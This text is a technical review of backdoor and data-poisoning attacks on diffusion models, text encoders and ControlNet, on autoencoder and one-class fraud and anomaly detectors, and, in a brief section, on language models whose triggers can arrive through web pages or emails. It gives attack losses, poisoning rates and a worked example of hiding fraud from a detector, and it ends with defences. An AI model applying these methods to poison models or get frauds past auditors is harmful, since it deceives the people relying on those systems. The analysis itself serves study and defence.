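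Chou and colleagues tried two triggers on CIFAR-10, a grey box and a small stop sign, with five target images each. They measured how closely the triggered outputs matched the target on a similarity index where 1 means identical. With 10% of the training images poisoned, every combination scored above 0.91. With 5%, scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.65, so their conclusion that 5% is enough in most settings seems too strong. Training from scratch for 400 passes through the data, instead of fine-tuning for 50, gave near-perfect copies at 5%. But the resulting model had an FID (lower is better) of 18 on ordinary noise, compared with 8.5 to 9.9 after fine-tuning. The models fine-tuned with 10% poison had FIDs between 7.4 and 11.0, better than the 14.8 of the public model they started from, so a customer choosing by FID would have picked a backdoored model.

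After delivery, the supplier faces the same obstacle as with a GAN, because the customer's own software draws the noise. *TERD* (2024), a paper on defences, describes the same assumption in later attacks, that the attacker has access to training and the backdoor works once a trigger is attached to the sampled noise. Such attacks suit an insider who runs the model, or an outsider if the service lets them supply the starting noise.

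Diffusion models can also clean up a blurred photograph or fill in a missing part. The input then includes a submitted picture, which gives outsiders a better chance of setting off a backdoor. Chou and colleagues damaged CIFAR-10 pictures with blur, lines and boxes and gave them to a backdoored model. It repaired the ordinary pictures but returned the attacker's target image when a picture contained the stop-sign trigger. Anyone who can send a photograph to a restoration service built on such a model could set off the backdoor, and a customer could do so by accident if the trigger were a common object.

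### More targets, faster samplers and better triggers

Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, extended the attack from a single target image to whole classes of images. Their triggered noise has the form

$$(1-\gamma)\,\delta + \gamma\,\epsilon$$

where $\delta$ is the trigger, for example a picture of Hello Kitty, and $\gamma$ sets how much random noise remains. The mixture at each training step is

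$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big(\gamma\epsilon + (1-\gamma)\delta\big)$$

and the network still learns to predict plain $\epsilon$. As a result, the generating software has to remove the trigger's contribution itself. TrojDiff's attacker therefore needs modified software as well as modified noise, which makes an outsider's job harder than with BadDiffusion.

The target $y$ can be drawn from a distribution. Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of target: a class from the model's own training data, a class from outside it, and a single picture. On CelebA, the attack success rate for a class from the training data reached 96.9%. The rate was above 98% in every test with an outside class, which is the more informative result. For a single picture, the mean squared error was around 0.0001.

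Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, then put the attack in a general form:

$$x'_t = \hat\alpha(t)\,y + \hat\rho(t)\,r + \hat\beta(t)\,\epsilon$$

The three functions set the amounts of target, triggered picture and noise at each step. BadDiffusion is the special case where they are $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, $1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, respectively. Other choices cover models that keep the image at full strength while adding increasing amounts of noise. The same approach also works on models that denoise a compressed version of the image.

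VillanDiffusion also fixed a weakness that let a customer unknowingly weaken the backdoor by changing the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into an image step by step. Many people replace the original sampler with a faster one that adds no fresh noise along the way. Chou and colleagues showed that the extra $r$ term in the network's output must then be twice as large. In one BadDiffusion test without this change, using the stop-sign trigger and 10% poison, the mean squared error from the target was 0.009 with the original sampler and 0.128 with a faster one called DDIM. An untampered model's error was 0.148, so changing the sampler had removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. VillanDiffusion worked with seven fast samplers at about 10% poison, but the attacker has to choose the type of sampler during training, through a setting in the loss.

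Those papers date from 2022 and 2023, and all three let the attacker pick almost any picture as the trigger. Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, instead search for a trigger that already pushes a clean model towards the target. They adjust the trigger $\delta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert a(t)\,y + b(t)\,\epsilon - M_\theta(\epsilon+\delta,\,t) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $M_\theta(\epsilon+\delta, t)$ is the half-finished image that the clean model makes from triggered noise, and the first two terms are the target with a matching amount of noise. The search leaves the model's weights alone. Fine-tuning, done as in VillanDiffusion, then has less to change. To hide the trigger, Truong and Le allow at most a fifth of the noise values to change, and none by more than 0.15.

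| Share of CIFAR-10 poisoned | Attack success rate, VillanDiffusion | Attack success rate, TooBad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 99% |

The search took about five minutes, compared with two hours for 50 passes of fine-tuning, and TooBad needed only three to five passes at 5% poison. Truong and Le argue that the lower poison rate makes a theoretical risk realistic. But their attacker still fine-tunes the model with an altered loss and publishes it, and anyone who can do that can poison as much data as they like. The added speed also doesn't help an outsider get the trigger into a customer's noise.

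Limiting the trigger so that it blends in with the noise also makes it harder to keep the target out of ordinary outputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, of which the trigger changes at most 614. Together, these changes move the noise by no more than $0.15\sqrt{614} \approx 3.7$ standard deviations in one direction, and ordinary noise sometimes strays far in that direction too. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart, any model that turns 98% of triggered draws into the target must do the same to at least about 5% of ordinary draws. This assumes that the attacker simply adds the trigger to standard noise, as the method describes. Truong and Le found a better FID than with rival attacks, but counting targets among ordinary outputs would be a more direct check.

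### Prompts and text encoders

A text-to-image system has two main parts that an attacker can alter. The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the diffusion network uses the embedding to steer its denoising. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) introduced a backdoor that sits in the encoder alone. When the prompt contains the trigger, the encoder outputs the embedding of a description the attacker chose, or adds an attribute such as a style to the original prompt's embedding. The diffusion network needs no changes, because it generates an image to match whatever embedding it receives. An attacker can thus upload one small component and wait for others to build it into their systems.

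When a backdoor's trigger is part of the prompt, anyone who writes a prompt can set it off. If the trigger is a rare string, the person who does so will usually be the attacker or a user who copies a prompt the attacker posted. A common word would affect far more people, but the odd results would also be easier to notice. The hidden attribute could be anything from black-and-white photography to a social stereotype.

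VillanDiffusion does the reverse and leaves the encoder untouched. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion network of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open text-to-image system, with the loss

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t, t, c') \rVert^2$$

where $c$ is the embedding of a caption, $c'$ is the embedding of the same caption with the trigger added, and $x_t$ and $y_t$ are noisy versions of the right image and the target. There is no correction term here. The second half is the ordinary training loss for a picture with a caption, so the caption does the work for which BadDiffusion had to change the mathematics.

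The trigger has to change the caption's embedding enough for the network to distinguish triggered captions from clean ones. Chou and colleagues tested triggers on two datasets, one of faces and one of Pokémon. The nonsense word "mignneko" changed the embedding a great deal and worked well on both. "Anonymous" worked on faces but badly on Pokémon, where it hardly changed the embedding. When clean and triggered captions have nearly the same embedding, the network tends to produce the target for both.

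Attackers no longer need to fine-tune the model either. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a paper on detection, describes a shift from poisoning training data to editing the model directly. EvilEdit, one such attack, changes a small number of weights in the layers that connect text to image, without any data or training.

A backdoor in the encoder can also do damage when the prompt contains no trigger. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) reproduced the *Rickrolling the Artist* attack on Stable Diffusion, with black-and-white photography as the hidden style. When they prompted the model for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, it produced a cat in colour. They argue that training pulls triggered prompts towards the target's embedding while holding most other prompts in place, which distorts the embedding space around prompts close in meaning to the target.

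They measured the movement of each prompt as

$$1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

where $f_{\text{clean}}$ and $f_{\text{bd}}$ are the embeddings from the clean and backdoored encoders. They compared 120 prompts that mentioned the target style with 120 neutral ones such as "a photo of a cat". On average the black-and-white prompts moved 9.4 times as far as the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.2 when the hidden style was blur and 1.5 when the target was a dog.

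The effect on the images was uneven. Chen and Zhu scored how well each image matched its prompt with CLIP, a separate model that compares pictures with text. Scores fell significantly more for black-and-white prompts than for neutral ones. The largest drop was about 0.10, or 33.4%, but typical drops were smaller. With the dog as the target, they found no significant difference overall. They argue that the worst-affected dog prompts still failed severely, but the difference between these and the worst-affected unrelated prompts was small. At the worst 5%, the score fell by 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones, and at the worst 1% the unrelated prompts did slightly worse.

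These results weaken the claim that an encoder backdoor leaves normal behaviour unchanged. Users can set off the damage by accident, and those who ask for the attacker's chosen style in plain words are the most likely to do so. A general test can still miss it because few of its prompts mention that style. When Chen and Zhu tried a lighter attack that trains only the encoder's embedding of one new word, the scores for black-and-white prompts hardly changed.

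### Conditioning images

ControlNet, an add-on for Stable Diffusion, steers the output with a guide image, such as an edge map, a depth map or a human pose. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) put a trigger in that guide image. They pasted a company logo into the bottom right corner of some training pictures, where it took up 10% of the area, and computed edge maps from the results. They then paired each map with a pornographic or otherwise unsafe image instead of the original picture. They trained ControlNet on the mix of clean and altered pairs with its ordinary loss and kept the main diffusion network frozen.

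The attack counted as successful when a separate classifier labeled the output unsafe and the output resembled the attacker's image. Lapid and Dubin used 1,000 training images for each dataset, so a 1% poisoning rate meant ten poisoned images.

| Dataset and model | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet, Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
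| CelebA-HQ, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ, Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and CelebA-HQ is a sharper version of CelebA. In the table, the success rate doesn't rise steadily with more poison. On faces with Stable Diffusion 2, it fell from 98% to 74% when there was five times as much poison. Each rate comes from 100 test images, and a sample that small could explain a difference of several points but not one of 24. The outcome probably varies a good deal between training runs.

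An unsuspecting user could set off this backdoor more easily than one whose trigger is in the noise, because people make edge maps from photographs they find, and a photograph can contain a logo. ControlNet also lets the user set how strongly the guide affects the image, and in Lapid and Dubin's tests the backdoor had almost no effect when this setting was below 0.4.

Lapid and Dubin assume that the attacker supplies some training data and has no part in the training. Their method mostly fits this assumption because it doesn't change the training loss. However, they stopped training early if the attack reached 100% success on a set of validation images, which someone who only supplies data could not do. They also expect victims to download a finished ControlNet, of which Hugging Face hosts more than 1,100 versions. Whoever uploads one can control every part of its training.

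### Poisoned data and nothing else

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked how the original *BadNets* method would affect a diffusion model if the attacker could change only the training data. They classify BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion as requiring control over the training data, the training objective and the sampling process (they treat triggered starting noise as a change to sampling). The attack on the text encoder requires the first two.

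They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes. They stamped a small pattern on pictures from the nine classes other than garbage trucks and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck". These pictures made up 10% of the training set. They left the real pictures of garbage trucks unstamped and trained the model in the standard way.

Afterwards Pan and colleagues gave the model the prompt "A photo of a garbage truck" 1,000 times and used a separate classifier to sort the results:

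| What the image shows | With the pattern | Without the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Something other than a garbage truck | 54% | 0.5% |
| A garbage truck | 19.4% | 26.1% |

Image quality hardly changed for other prompts, with an FID of 22.88 against 22.91 for a normal model. But anyone who types the garbage truck prompt will see the damage, because the trigger is an ordinary request. The stamped pattern, which would be the trigger in a classifier, appears in the output here. This attack is of little use to someone who wants a secret trigger, but it would suit someone who wants to spoil a particular subject for every user.

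The 19.4% is the strangest of these results because no training picture showed a garbage truck with the pattern on it. The model must have combined the truck and the pattern itself. A classifier cannot fail in a comparable way because it only returns a label.

Pan and colleagues also found that the pattern appears more often in the model's output than in its training data, an effect they call trigger amplification. About 73% of the images generated from the garbage truck prompt had the pattern. If the ten classes were of equal size, about half of the training pictures with that caption had it too, so the share grew by a factor of roughly one and a half. Comparing the 73% with the share of stamped pictures in the whole training set, which was 10%, would overstate the growth as sevenfold. Raising the guidance weight, a setting that makes the model follow the prompt more closely, strengthened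 the effect. The effect also appeared in a clean-label attack, in which every stamped picture kept its correct caption.

The amount of poison changes the kind of failure as well as its frequency. At 1%, most images with the pattern still showed the subject in the prompt. Wrong subjects became more common from about 5%, and by 10% they appeared in most images with the pattern. Pan and colleagues attribute the shift to the growing influence of the wrong captions. When few pictures are poisoned, the model still learns what a garbage truck looks like and picks up the pattern as an extra detail, but when many are, it learns that the caption can also mean a church or a dog. They also found that stamping the pattern on duplicated pictures makes the model copy its training images more closely.

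### Language models

Someone other than the user can set off a backdoor in a language model. The model's input can include a web page, an email or another model's answer, and whoever wrote that text could have put the trigger in it. Tong and colleagues built a backdoored judge that worked this way.

Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to backdoor each model, regardless of how much data it trained on. Their smallest model trained on 6 billion tokens and their largest on 260 billion, about 43 times as many. If the attack depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would have needed some 10,000 documents. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead.

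The diffusion studies nearly always report the amount of poisoned data as a percentage, which can make small and large attacks hard to compare. TooBad's 0.2% of CIFAR-10 is 100 images, while 1% of the data in the ControlNet study is ten. These experiments varied the percentage but kept the dataset about the same size, so they can't show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned images matters more.

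The answer probably depends on how rare the trigger is. When a phrase occurs only in the attacker's documents, additional clean text doesn't contradict what the model learns about it. In Pan and colleagues' garbage truck experiment, poisoned and clean pictures had the same caption, so each additional clean picture made the model more likely to generate a normal truck. An attacker who can only contribute data should therefore find it easier to plant a rare trigger than to corrupt a common request, but must then get that trigger into someone's prompt.

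## Getting past fraud and anomaly detectors

An attacker can get a trigger into a fraud detector more easily than into an image generator's starting noise, because the detector has to process the fraudster's own invoice or payment. Salem and colleagues warned that an attacker who backdoors an autoencoder could get past the fraud and anomaly detectors built on it, but they didn't test this on a detector. For their claim to hold, the detector must judge records by how well the autoencoder reproduces them. The attacker must also be able to influence the autoencoder's training and put a trigger in a record, and the triggered output must make a fraudulent record look normal. The outputs they demonstrated would instead make the record look abnormal.

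### Scoring records by reconstruction error

The owner of such a detector trains an autoencoder on records that are all, or nearly all, normal. The software then flags any new record $x$, made up of $n$ numbers, whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - x'_j)^2 > \tau$$

The method depends on the bottleneck, the narrow layer between encoder and decoder. This layer holds too few numbers to copy every possible record, so the network learns to encode common patterns, such as which accounts usually go with which types of document. If a record breaks those patterns, the decoder's output should differ from it.

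Salem and colleagues cite *Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks* (Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues, 2017) as an example of fraud detection with autoencoders. The paper proposed the method for company accounts and used a year of journal entries, the individual postings in a company's books, from each of two SAP accounting systems. The larger set had 307,457 lines with six fields each. The researchers represented every possible value of every field with its own 0 or 1, so each line became 401 numbers, which the autoencoder compressed into three.

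The researchers added 95 artificial anomalies to this ledger. Some contained a value that never occurred in the real data, which is often a mistake. Others combined ordinary values in a way that never occurred, which is more typical of fraud because fraudsters imitate normal activity. The researchers kept only networks that flagged all 95. The shallowest of these flagged 19,233 lines and the deepest flagged 482. With the best settings for each method, the autoencoder flagged 167 lines and the next-best method flagged 343. The real entries flagged by the autoencoder included shipments invoiced in an unusual currency and rent payments that differed slightly from the usual amount. Auditors considered these worth following up, but nobody established that they were fraud.

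This was only a proposal, though tested on real ledgers, so it is weak evidence that companies rely on autoencoders to catch fraud. More recent work suggests that auditors still depend mainly on rules. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues, 2026) describes rule-based tests of journal entries as a mandatory part of annual audits. The tests flag large amounts or weekend postings, for example, and produce long lists for auditors to read. The researchers studied whether machine learning could shorten these lists, using 51,076 invented transactions of a garden tool company, 573 of them anomalous.

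The rules caught all 573 anomalies because the researchers had placed every anomaly among entries that the rules pick out. They also raised 10,019 false alarms. The autoencoder flagged only the records whose error was above the 99th percentile, about 511 in all, so it could not have caught every anomaly. An isolation forest, which splits the records at random and looks for those separated from the rest soonest, caught 554.

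The premise is stronger outside accounting. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) calls autoencoders one of the most popular designs for anomaly detection and lists uses in industrial inspection, medical imaging and network security.

### The backdoor in the autoencoder

Salem and colleagues trained autoencoders on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, with a coloured square in the corner of the image as the trigger. For most batches of training images, they used the ordinary reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}(x, x')$. For the rest, they added the square to the images and replaced the loss with $\mathcal{L}(x_t, x')$, where $x_t$ is the attacker's target, either a single fixed image or the inverse of the input, with light and dark reversed.

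| Dataset | Size of trigger in pixels | Increase in clean error, fixed target | Increase in clean error, inverse target | Distance from the inverse when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 × 5 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 | 0.0027 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 × 7 | 0.0006 | 0.0009 | 0.0107 |
| CelebA | 20 × 20 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.0036 |

All of these are mean squared errors. With a fixed image as the target, the triggered output matched it almost exactly on every dataset.

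The increases in clean error are small only in absolute terms, because the original errors were also small. On CelebA, the model with the inverse target had a clean error of 0.0031, about 16% higher than an honest model's. With the fixed target, the error was about 29% higher. A customer would need an honest model for comparison to notice the increase. The owner of a detector would probably set its threshold from the delivered model's errors, which would hide the increase.

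The experiment shows that an attacker can control what an autoencoder returns. A detector, however, compares the output with the input and not with the attacker's target. Suppose that a pixel is equally likely to have any brightness from 0 to 1. Its inverse is $1-x$, and the expected squared difference is

$$\int_0^1 \big(x-(1-x)\big)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{3}$$

This is more than 100 times the clean CelebA error. If the target is a fixed image with brightness $c$ at that pixel, the expected squared difference is

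$$\frac{1}{12} + \left(c-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

which is never below 0.083, or about 27 times the clean error. Pixels in real photographs are not evenly spread, so the exact figures would vary, but an image would have to be almost entirely mid-grey for its inverse to resemble it.

The demonstrated backdoor would therefore raise alarms if used against a detector. An attacker could still use it to overwhelm auditors with false alerts or cast suspicion on someone else's records. A fixed target could also hide fraud if the autoencoder cleaned up records and a second model inspected only the cleaned versions, but such a system would not judge records by their reconstruction error.

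### A small example

Suppose each record contains the amount a company ordered and the amount it paid, both on a scale from 0 to 1, plus a reference code that can carry a trigger. For simplicity, the detector leaves the code out when it calculates reconstruction error. The two amounts match in normal records, so an autoencoder with a single number in its bottleneck can reproduce both exactly by storing their average and returning it twice.

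Set the threshold at 0.01. A fraudulent record with 0.2 ordered and 0.8 paid comes back as (0.5, 0.5). The error is $(0.3^2 + 0.3^2)/2 = 0.09$, so the detector flags it. With a backdoor and a trigger in the reference code, the result depends on the attacker's target:

| Target | Output | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed normal record | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.13 | Flagged |
| The inverse of the record | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.36 | Flagged |
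| The record itself | (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | Passed |

An attacker cannot hide the fraud here by replacing it with an innocent record. The closest candidate is (0.5, 0.5), which the model already returns without a backdoor. A fixed target helps only if it is the fraudulent record itself, and the attacker then has to know every figure in advance.

To get a range of frauds past the detector, the attacker needs the autoencoder to reproduce them accurately when they carry the trigger and badly when they don't. The attacker could teach it to reproduce triggered frauds by adding them to the training data, without changing the loss or the rest of the training procedure, because an autoencoder is already trained to reproduce its input. It is harder to stop the model from also learning to reproduce frauds without the trigger. If it did, the detector would have a general blind spot instead of a backdoor.

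### What fits through the bottleneck

The bottleneck is supposed to prevent accurate copies of anomalies. In the example, the bottleneck is a single number, which in practice can't hold two unrelated amounts. The attacker can get around this by always overpaying by 0.6, so that the ordered amount determines the whole record.

Normal records use bottleneck values from 0 to 1. When the reference code contains the trigger, the encoder could store the ordered amount plus 2. The decoder would then turn any value $v$ of 2 or more into $(v-2,\ v-1.4)$. The fraudulent record (0.2, 0.8) is encoded as 2.2 and comes back as (0.2, 0.8), with no error. Without the trigger, the same record still comes back as (0.5, 0.5) and the detector flags it. The bottleneck therefore limits the variety of frauds that one backdoor can hide, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

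A real ledger network might have similar room. Schreyer and colleagues reported the average values of their three bottleneck numbers for each type of entry:

| Type of entry | Average bottleneck values |
|---|---|
| Regular | −1.7, 37.3, 44.8 |
| Unusual combination of values | −15.1, 19.0, 23.4 |
| Unusual single value | −13.0, −20.6, −50.6 |

The encoder already mapped anomalies and regular entries to different places, so it keeps some of the information needed to recognise anomalies. The decoder had not learned to rebuild them, but an attacker who controls training might be able to teach it to, at least for a narrow family of frauds. However, averages can't show how much detail the encoder keeps about each entry.

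Adding a few frauds to the training data would probably not be enough to get them past the detector. Schreyer and colleagues trained on the ledger that already contained their 95 anomalies, about 0.03% of the lines, and the networks they kept still reproduced all 95 badly enough to flag them. But Bouman and Heskes cite several studies in which autoencoders easily learned to reproduce anomalies in their training data. The number of similar examples probably matters, so an attacker would want many examples of one kind of fraud.

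Bouman and Heskes also show that some anomalies go undetected even without an attacker. They prove that a linear autoencoder perfectly reproduces certain points at any distance from the training data. The small example has the same flaw. If a company orders 50 and pays 50 on a scale where normal amounts stop at 1, the error is zero because the amounts match.

They found the same problem in a nonlinear network with only two numbers in its bottleneck, trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. By decoding different bottleneck values, they made an image that resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, compared with at least 8.47 for every training image. The problem appeared only in some runs, depending on the digits and the random starting weights. An attacker who exploits such a gap is also limited to whatever anomalies the network happens to reproduce, whereas a backdoor would be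 built around a fraud the attacker chose.

A GAN can also serve as a detector. Software searches for the noise vector that makes the generator's output closest to a record and uses the remaining difference as the anomaly score. The GAN backdoor that Salem and colleagues built would be hard to exploit here because the detector's search determines the noise. A search within the normal range would not include their trigger value of −100, even if the generator could produce the fraudulent record from it.

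No published experiment appears to have planted a triggered backdoor in an autoencoder or GAN fraud detector and measured how many frauds went undetected. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026) attacks an "anomaly detection model" for network traffic, but that model is a classifier. More broadly, according to *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), most backdoor studies still assume a supervised classifier and measure success by changed labels.

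### Detectors that measure distance

Researchers have tested backdoors on another family of anomaly detectors. In Deep SVDD, the best known of these, a network $f$ turns each record into a point, and training gathers the points for normal records around a centre $c$. The anomaly score is the distance from that centre:

$$s(x) = \lVert f(x) - c \rVert^2$$

An attacker only has to move a triggered anomaly close enough to the centre. The network doesn't have to reproduce the record faithfully, as it does in the autoencoder attack.

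In *BadSAD*, Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2024) attacked a version called DeepSAD, which also trains on a few labelled anomalies and pushes them away from the centre. Their attacker, a supplier who controls the whole training process, adds white squares to the four corners of some normal images and leaves their labels correct.

This alone worked badly, because DeepSAD can push anomalies so far out that the squares don't bring them back. Cheng and colleagues therefore added two terms to the loss. One keeps the stamped images closer in direction to normal images than the anomalies are, using

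$$\max\{\cos(f(x^+), f(x^-)) - \cos(f(x^+), f(x_p)) + m,\ 0\}$$

where $x^+$ is a normal image, $x^-$ an anomaly, $x_p$ a stamped normal image and $m$ a margin. The other term packs the stamped images into one tight cluster and the anomalies into another.

Each experiment used one class of images as normal and the rest as anomalies, and every class had a turn as the normal one. In the table below, each cell gives the detector's AUC on clean images, followed by the share of triggered anomalies that it passed as normal. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal image, so 50 is no better than guessing. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothes.

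| Dataset | Honest detector | Poisoned data, correct labels | Poisoned data, wrong labels | BadSAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.6 / 0% | 98.0 / 4% | 98.5 / 85% | 96.2 / 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.1 / 2% | 93.4 / 19% | 94.2 / 80% | 91.0 / 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.4 / 27% | 77.7 / 55% | 72.4 / 71% | 67.5 / 87% |

The results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are strong evidence that a backdoor can make an anomaly detector miss anomalies that contain the trigger. The attack was much less stealthy on CIFAR-10, where AUC fell by ten points. On that dataset, even a detector without the backdoor missed more than a quarter of the triggered anomalies.

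Cheng and colleagues conclude that poisoned data is not sufficient to plant the trigger. Their own table supports this only when the labels are correct. When they stamped anomalies and labelled them normal, as in *BadNets*, at least 80% of the triggered anomalies passed on the two easier datasets, with no loss of AUC. Someone who can mislabel training examples could therefore do most of the damage without touching the loss. (They also tried two subtler triggers, but the results for these are identical for nearly every class, which suggests an error in at least one set.)

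Lowering the detection threshold didn't help much. On MNIST, more than 87% of triggered anomalies still passed at every threshold in the range where the detector worked best. On CIFAR-10, just one of the four trigger squares let 61% to 99% of anomalies pass, depending on the class, so an accidental mark on a photograph might set off the backdoor.

### Hiding bad entries in a sequence

Computer logs are sequences of events, and an intrusion can show up as a few odd entries among many normal ones. In *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models*, Cheng and Yuan (2024) attacked Deep SVDD and a related detector, OC4Seq, which also examines shorter stretches of each sequence. They used logs from two supercomputers, BlueGene/L and Thunderbird, cut into sequences of 40 entries.

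Their method needs no anomalies in the training data. They picked 50 normal sequences and made 200 versions of each, replacing six entries with other normal ones. These 10,000 sequences made up a tenth of the training set. Because the entries in those six positions kept changing while the other 34 stayed the same, the network learned to give the six positions little weight. The 34 fixed entries are the trigger, and the attacker can later put abnormal entries in the other six positions. Two extra loss terms keep the altered sequences near the centre and close to their originals.

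Performance on clean data mostly held up, and the F1 score, which combines missed anomalies and false alarms, rose slightly in three of four tests. In the fourth, OC4Seq on Thunderbird, the share of ordinary anomalies caught fell from 82.8% to 70.6%, a drop that a customer with a validation set could notice.

Clean detectors also missed many of these attacks. Clean Deep SVDD classified 99.9% of Thunderbird attacks as normal when the sequence had one abnormal entry, and 14.2% when it had six. Clean OC4Seq classified 98% of BlueGene/L attacks as normal with five abnormal entries and 32.7% with six. Cheng and Yuan report that the backdoored detectors kept a high attack success rate with several abnormal entries. The backdoor is therefore most useful for intrusions that leave many abnormal log entries. The attacker must also get the system to log the 34 trigger entries in the right order, which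 the experiment assumed was possible.

### Who can influence the training

Both of these attacks assume that the victim outsources training, which is more realistic for large image models than for accounting. Gronewald and colleagues plan to train a new model for each audit on the client's own records, so a malicious supplier would have no finished detector to upload. An attacker could still tamper with the training software. *CatBack* (2025), a study of backdoors in models of tabular data, lists changes to the training code or data loader as one way to plant them. Training a detector on synthetic records from someone else's generator would give attackers another route.

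People inside a company under audit have the easiest access to the audit model's training data, because they write the records. A similar situation arises in factories, where operators regularly retrain detectors on new sensor readings. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), the attacker controls a sensor and feeds slightly false readings to an autoencoder detector, hoping that each retraining makes it accept a little larger deviation. The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular false signal as normal, so the attack uses no trigger.

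The researchers tried ten attacks recorded at a small water treatment plant built for research. None worked at full strength. After they weakened the false signals, four went undetected, including one that needed no poison because its error was already below the threshold. Lowering the threshold stopped that attack, and adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three. The attacker had every advantage, including knowledge of the model's weights and the retraining schedule.

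The later *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) describes the same two algorithms as effective on both synthetic and real data. The two papers differ in emphasis, but the water plant results suggest that physical links between readings make it hard to train a detector to accept large falsifications. When the record includes a tank's level, inflow and pumps, a false level has to be consistent with the other readings. Accounting records have some similar links, such as matching debits and credits, but a person posting entries can often falsify both sides.

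### Easier ways to hide a fraud

A fraud classifier is a simpler target than an autoencoder because the attacker only has to train it to output the label "legitimate" whenever the trigger is present. An autoencoder has to reproduce the whole fraudulent record, which meant 401 numbers in Schreyer and colleagues' larger ledger. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a case study from insurance, suggests that altering the data from a single branch could be enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier. It also notes that methods for images don't carry over easily to tables, where altered values must still make sense. For example, a white square used as a trigger in images has no obvious equivalent in a field that accepts only existing account names.

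An insider may be able to evade a detector without tampering with it. *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting* (Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues, 2019) describes how someone could train a generative model on a company's journal entries and use it to write convincing false ones. The insider could replace a suspicious posting with false entries, for example by splitting up a payment that would have exceeded an approval limit, or add false entries alongside it so that a rarely used account no longer looks rare.

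Adding false entries requires access to the company's books but no knowledge of the auditor's software. The same entries may work against several tools, whereas a backdoor affects only the model that contains it. But false entries leave more evidence, because an auditor could check each one against a bank statement or a delivery. Auditors also compare the ledger's totals with published accounts, which limits how much a fraudster can add or remove. With a working backdoor, the attacker would only have to add a trigger to the fraudulent entry itself.

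### Protecting a detector

The most obvious protection is to add a second detector of a different kind, but how the owner combines the two matters. Gronewald and colleagues first sent auditors only the entries that both the rules and a model had flagged. With the isolation forest, this cut false alarms from 10,019 to 1,214 but missed 19 anomalies. When they instead gave the rules' results to the model as extra inputs, it caught all 573 anomalies with 1,881 false alarms.

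In both arrangements, a backdoored model could dismiss a fraud that the rules had caught. To prevent this, auditors would have to read everything that either method flagged, which would lose the savings that made the model attractive. As a compromise, they could read all the large entries that the model dismissed and a random sample of the rest. Gronewald and colleagues recommend checking the dismissed entries because they could contain costly errors even without a backdoor.

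The second detector should also come from a separate source, because poisoned data from a shared source could affect both. Owners can record who supplied the data, the code and any starting weights. A checksum confirms that a file is the one the supplier published, but not that the supplier was honest. Ledger autoencoders are small enough for an owner to train another one from scratch with different software. Records that score high on one and low on the other are worth checking, although two models without backdoors will sometimes disagree too.

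Some checks can run outside the network. Schreyer and colleagues combined the reconstruction error with a count of how often each value in an entry occurs in the ledger. Tampering with the autoencoder doesn't change those counts, so a separate list of rare values would still include a payment to a newly created account. The list would miss a fraud made up of common values in an unusual combination.

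The owner can also limit which fields reach the model. Gronewald and colleagues removed the free text and the reference number before training, so a trigger in either field would have no effect. Their model still received the account, the user, the tax rate, the amount and the delay before posting. A supplier who sends an invoice mainly influences the amount and the date, and rounding the amount would remove a trigger hidden in its last digits. These measures protect less against an employee who posts entries, because that person can set nearly every field the model needs.

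## Backdoors passed on through synthetic training data

A company that trains its own fraud detector instead of buying one may still get some of its training data from someone else's generator. If that generator adds a mark to the records of one class, the detector can learn to associate the mark with that class. The attacker then only has to add the mark to an input to the detector, and the generator doesn't need a trigger. Researchers have shown that this attack works with images.

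### From the generator to the classifier

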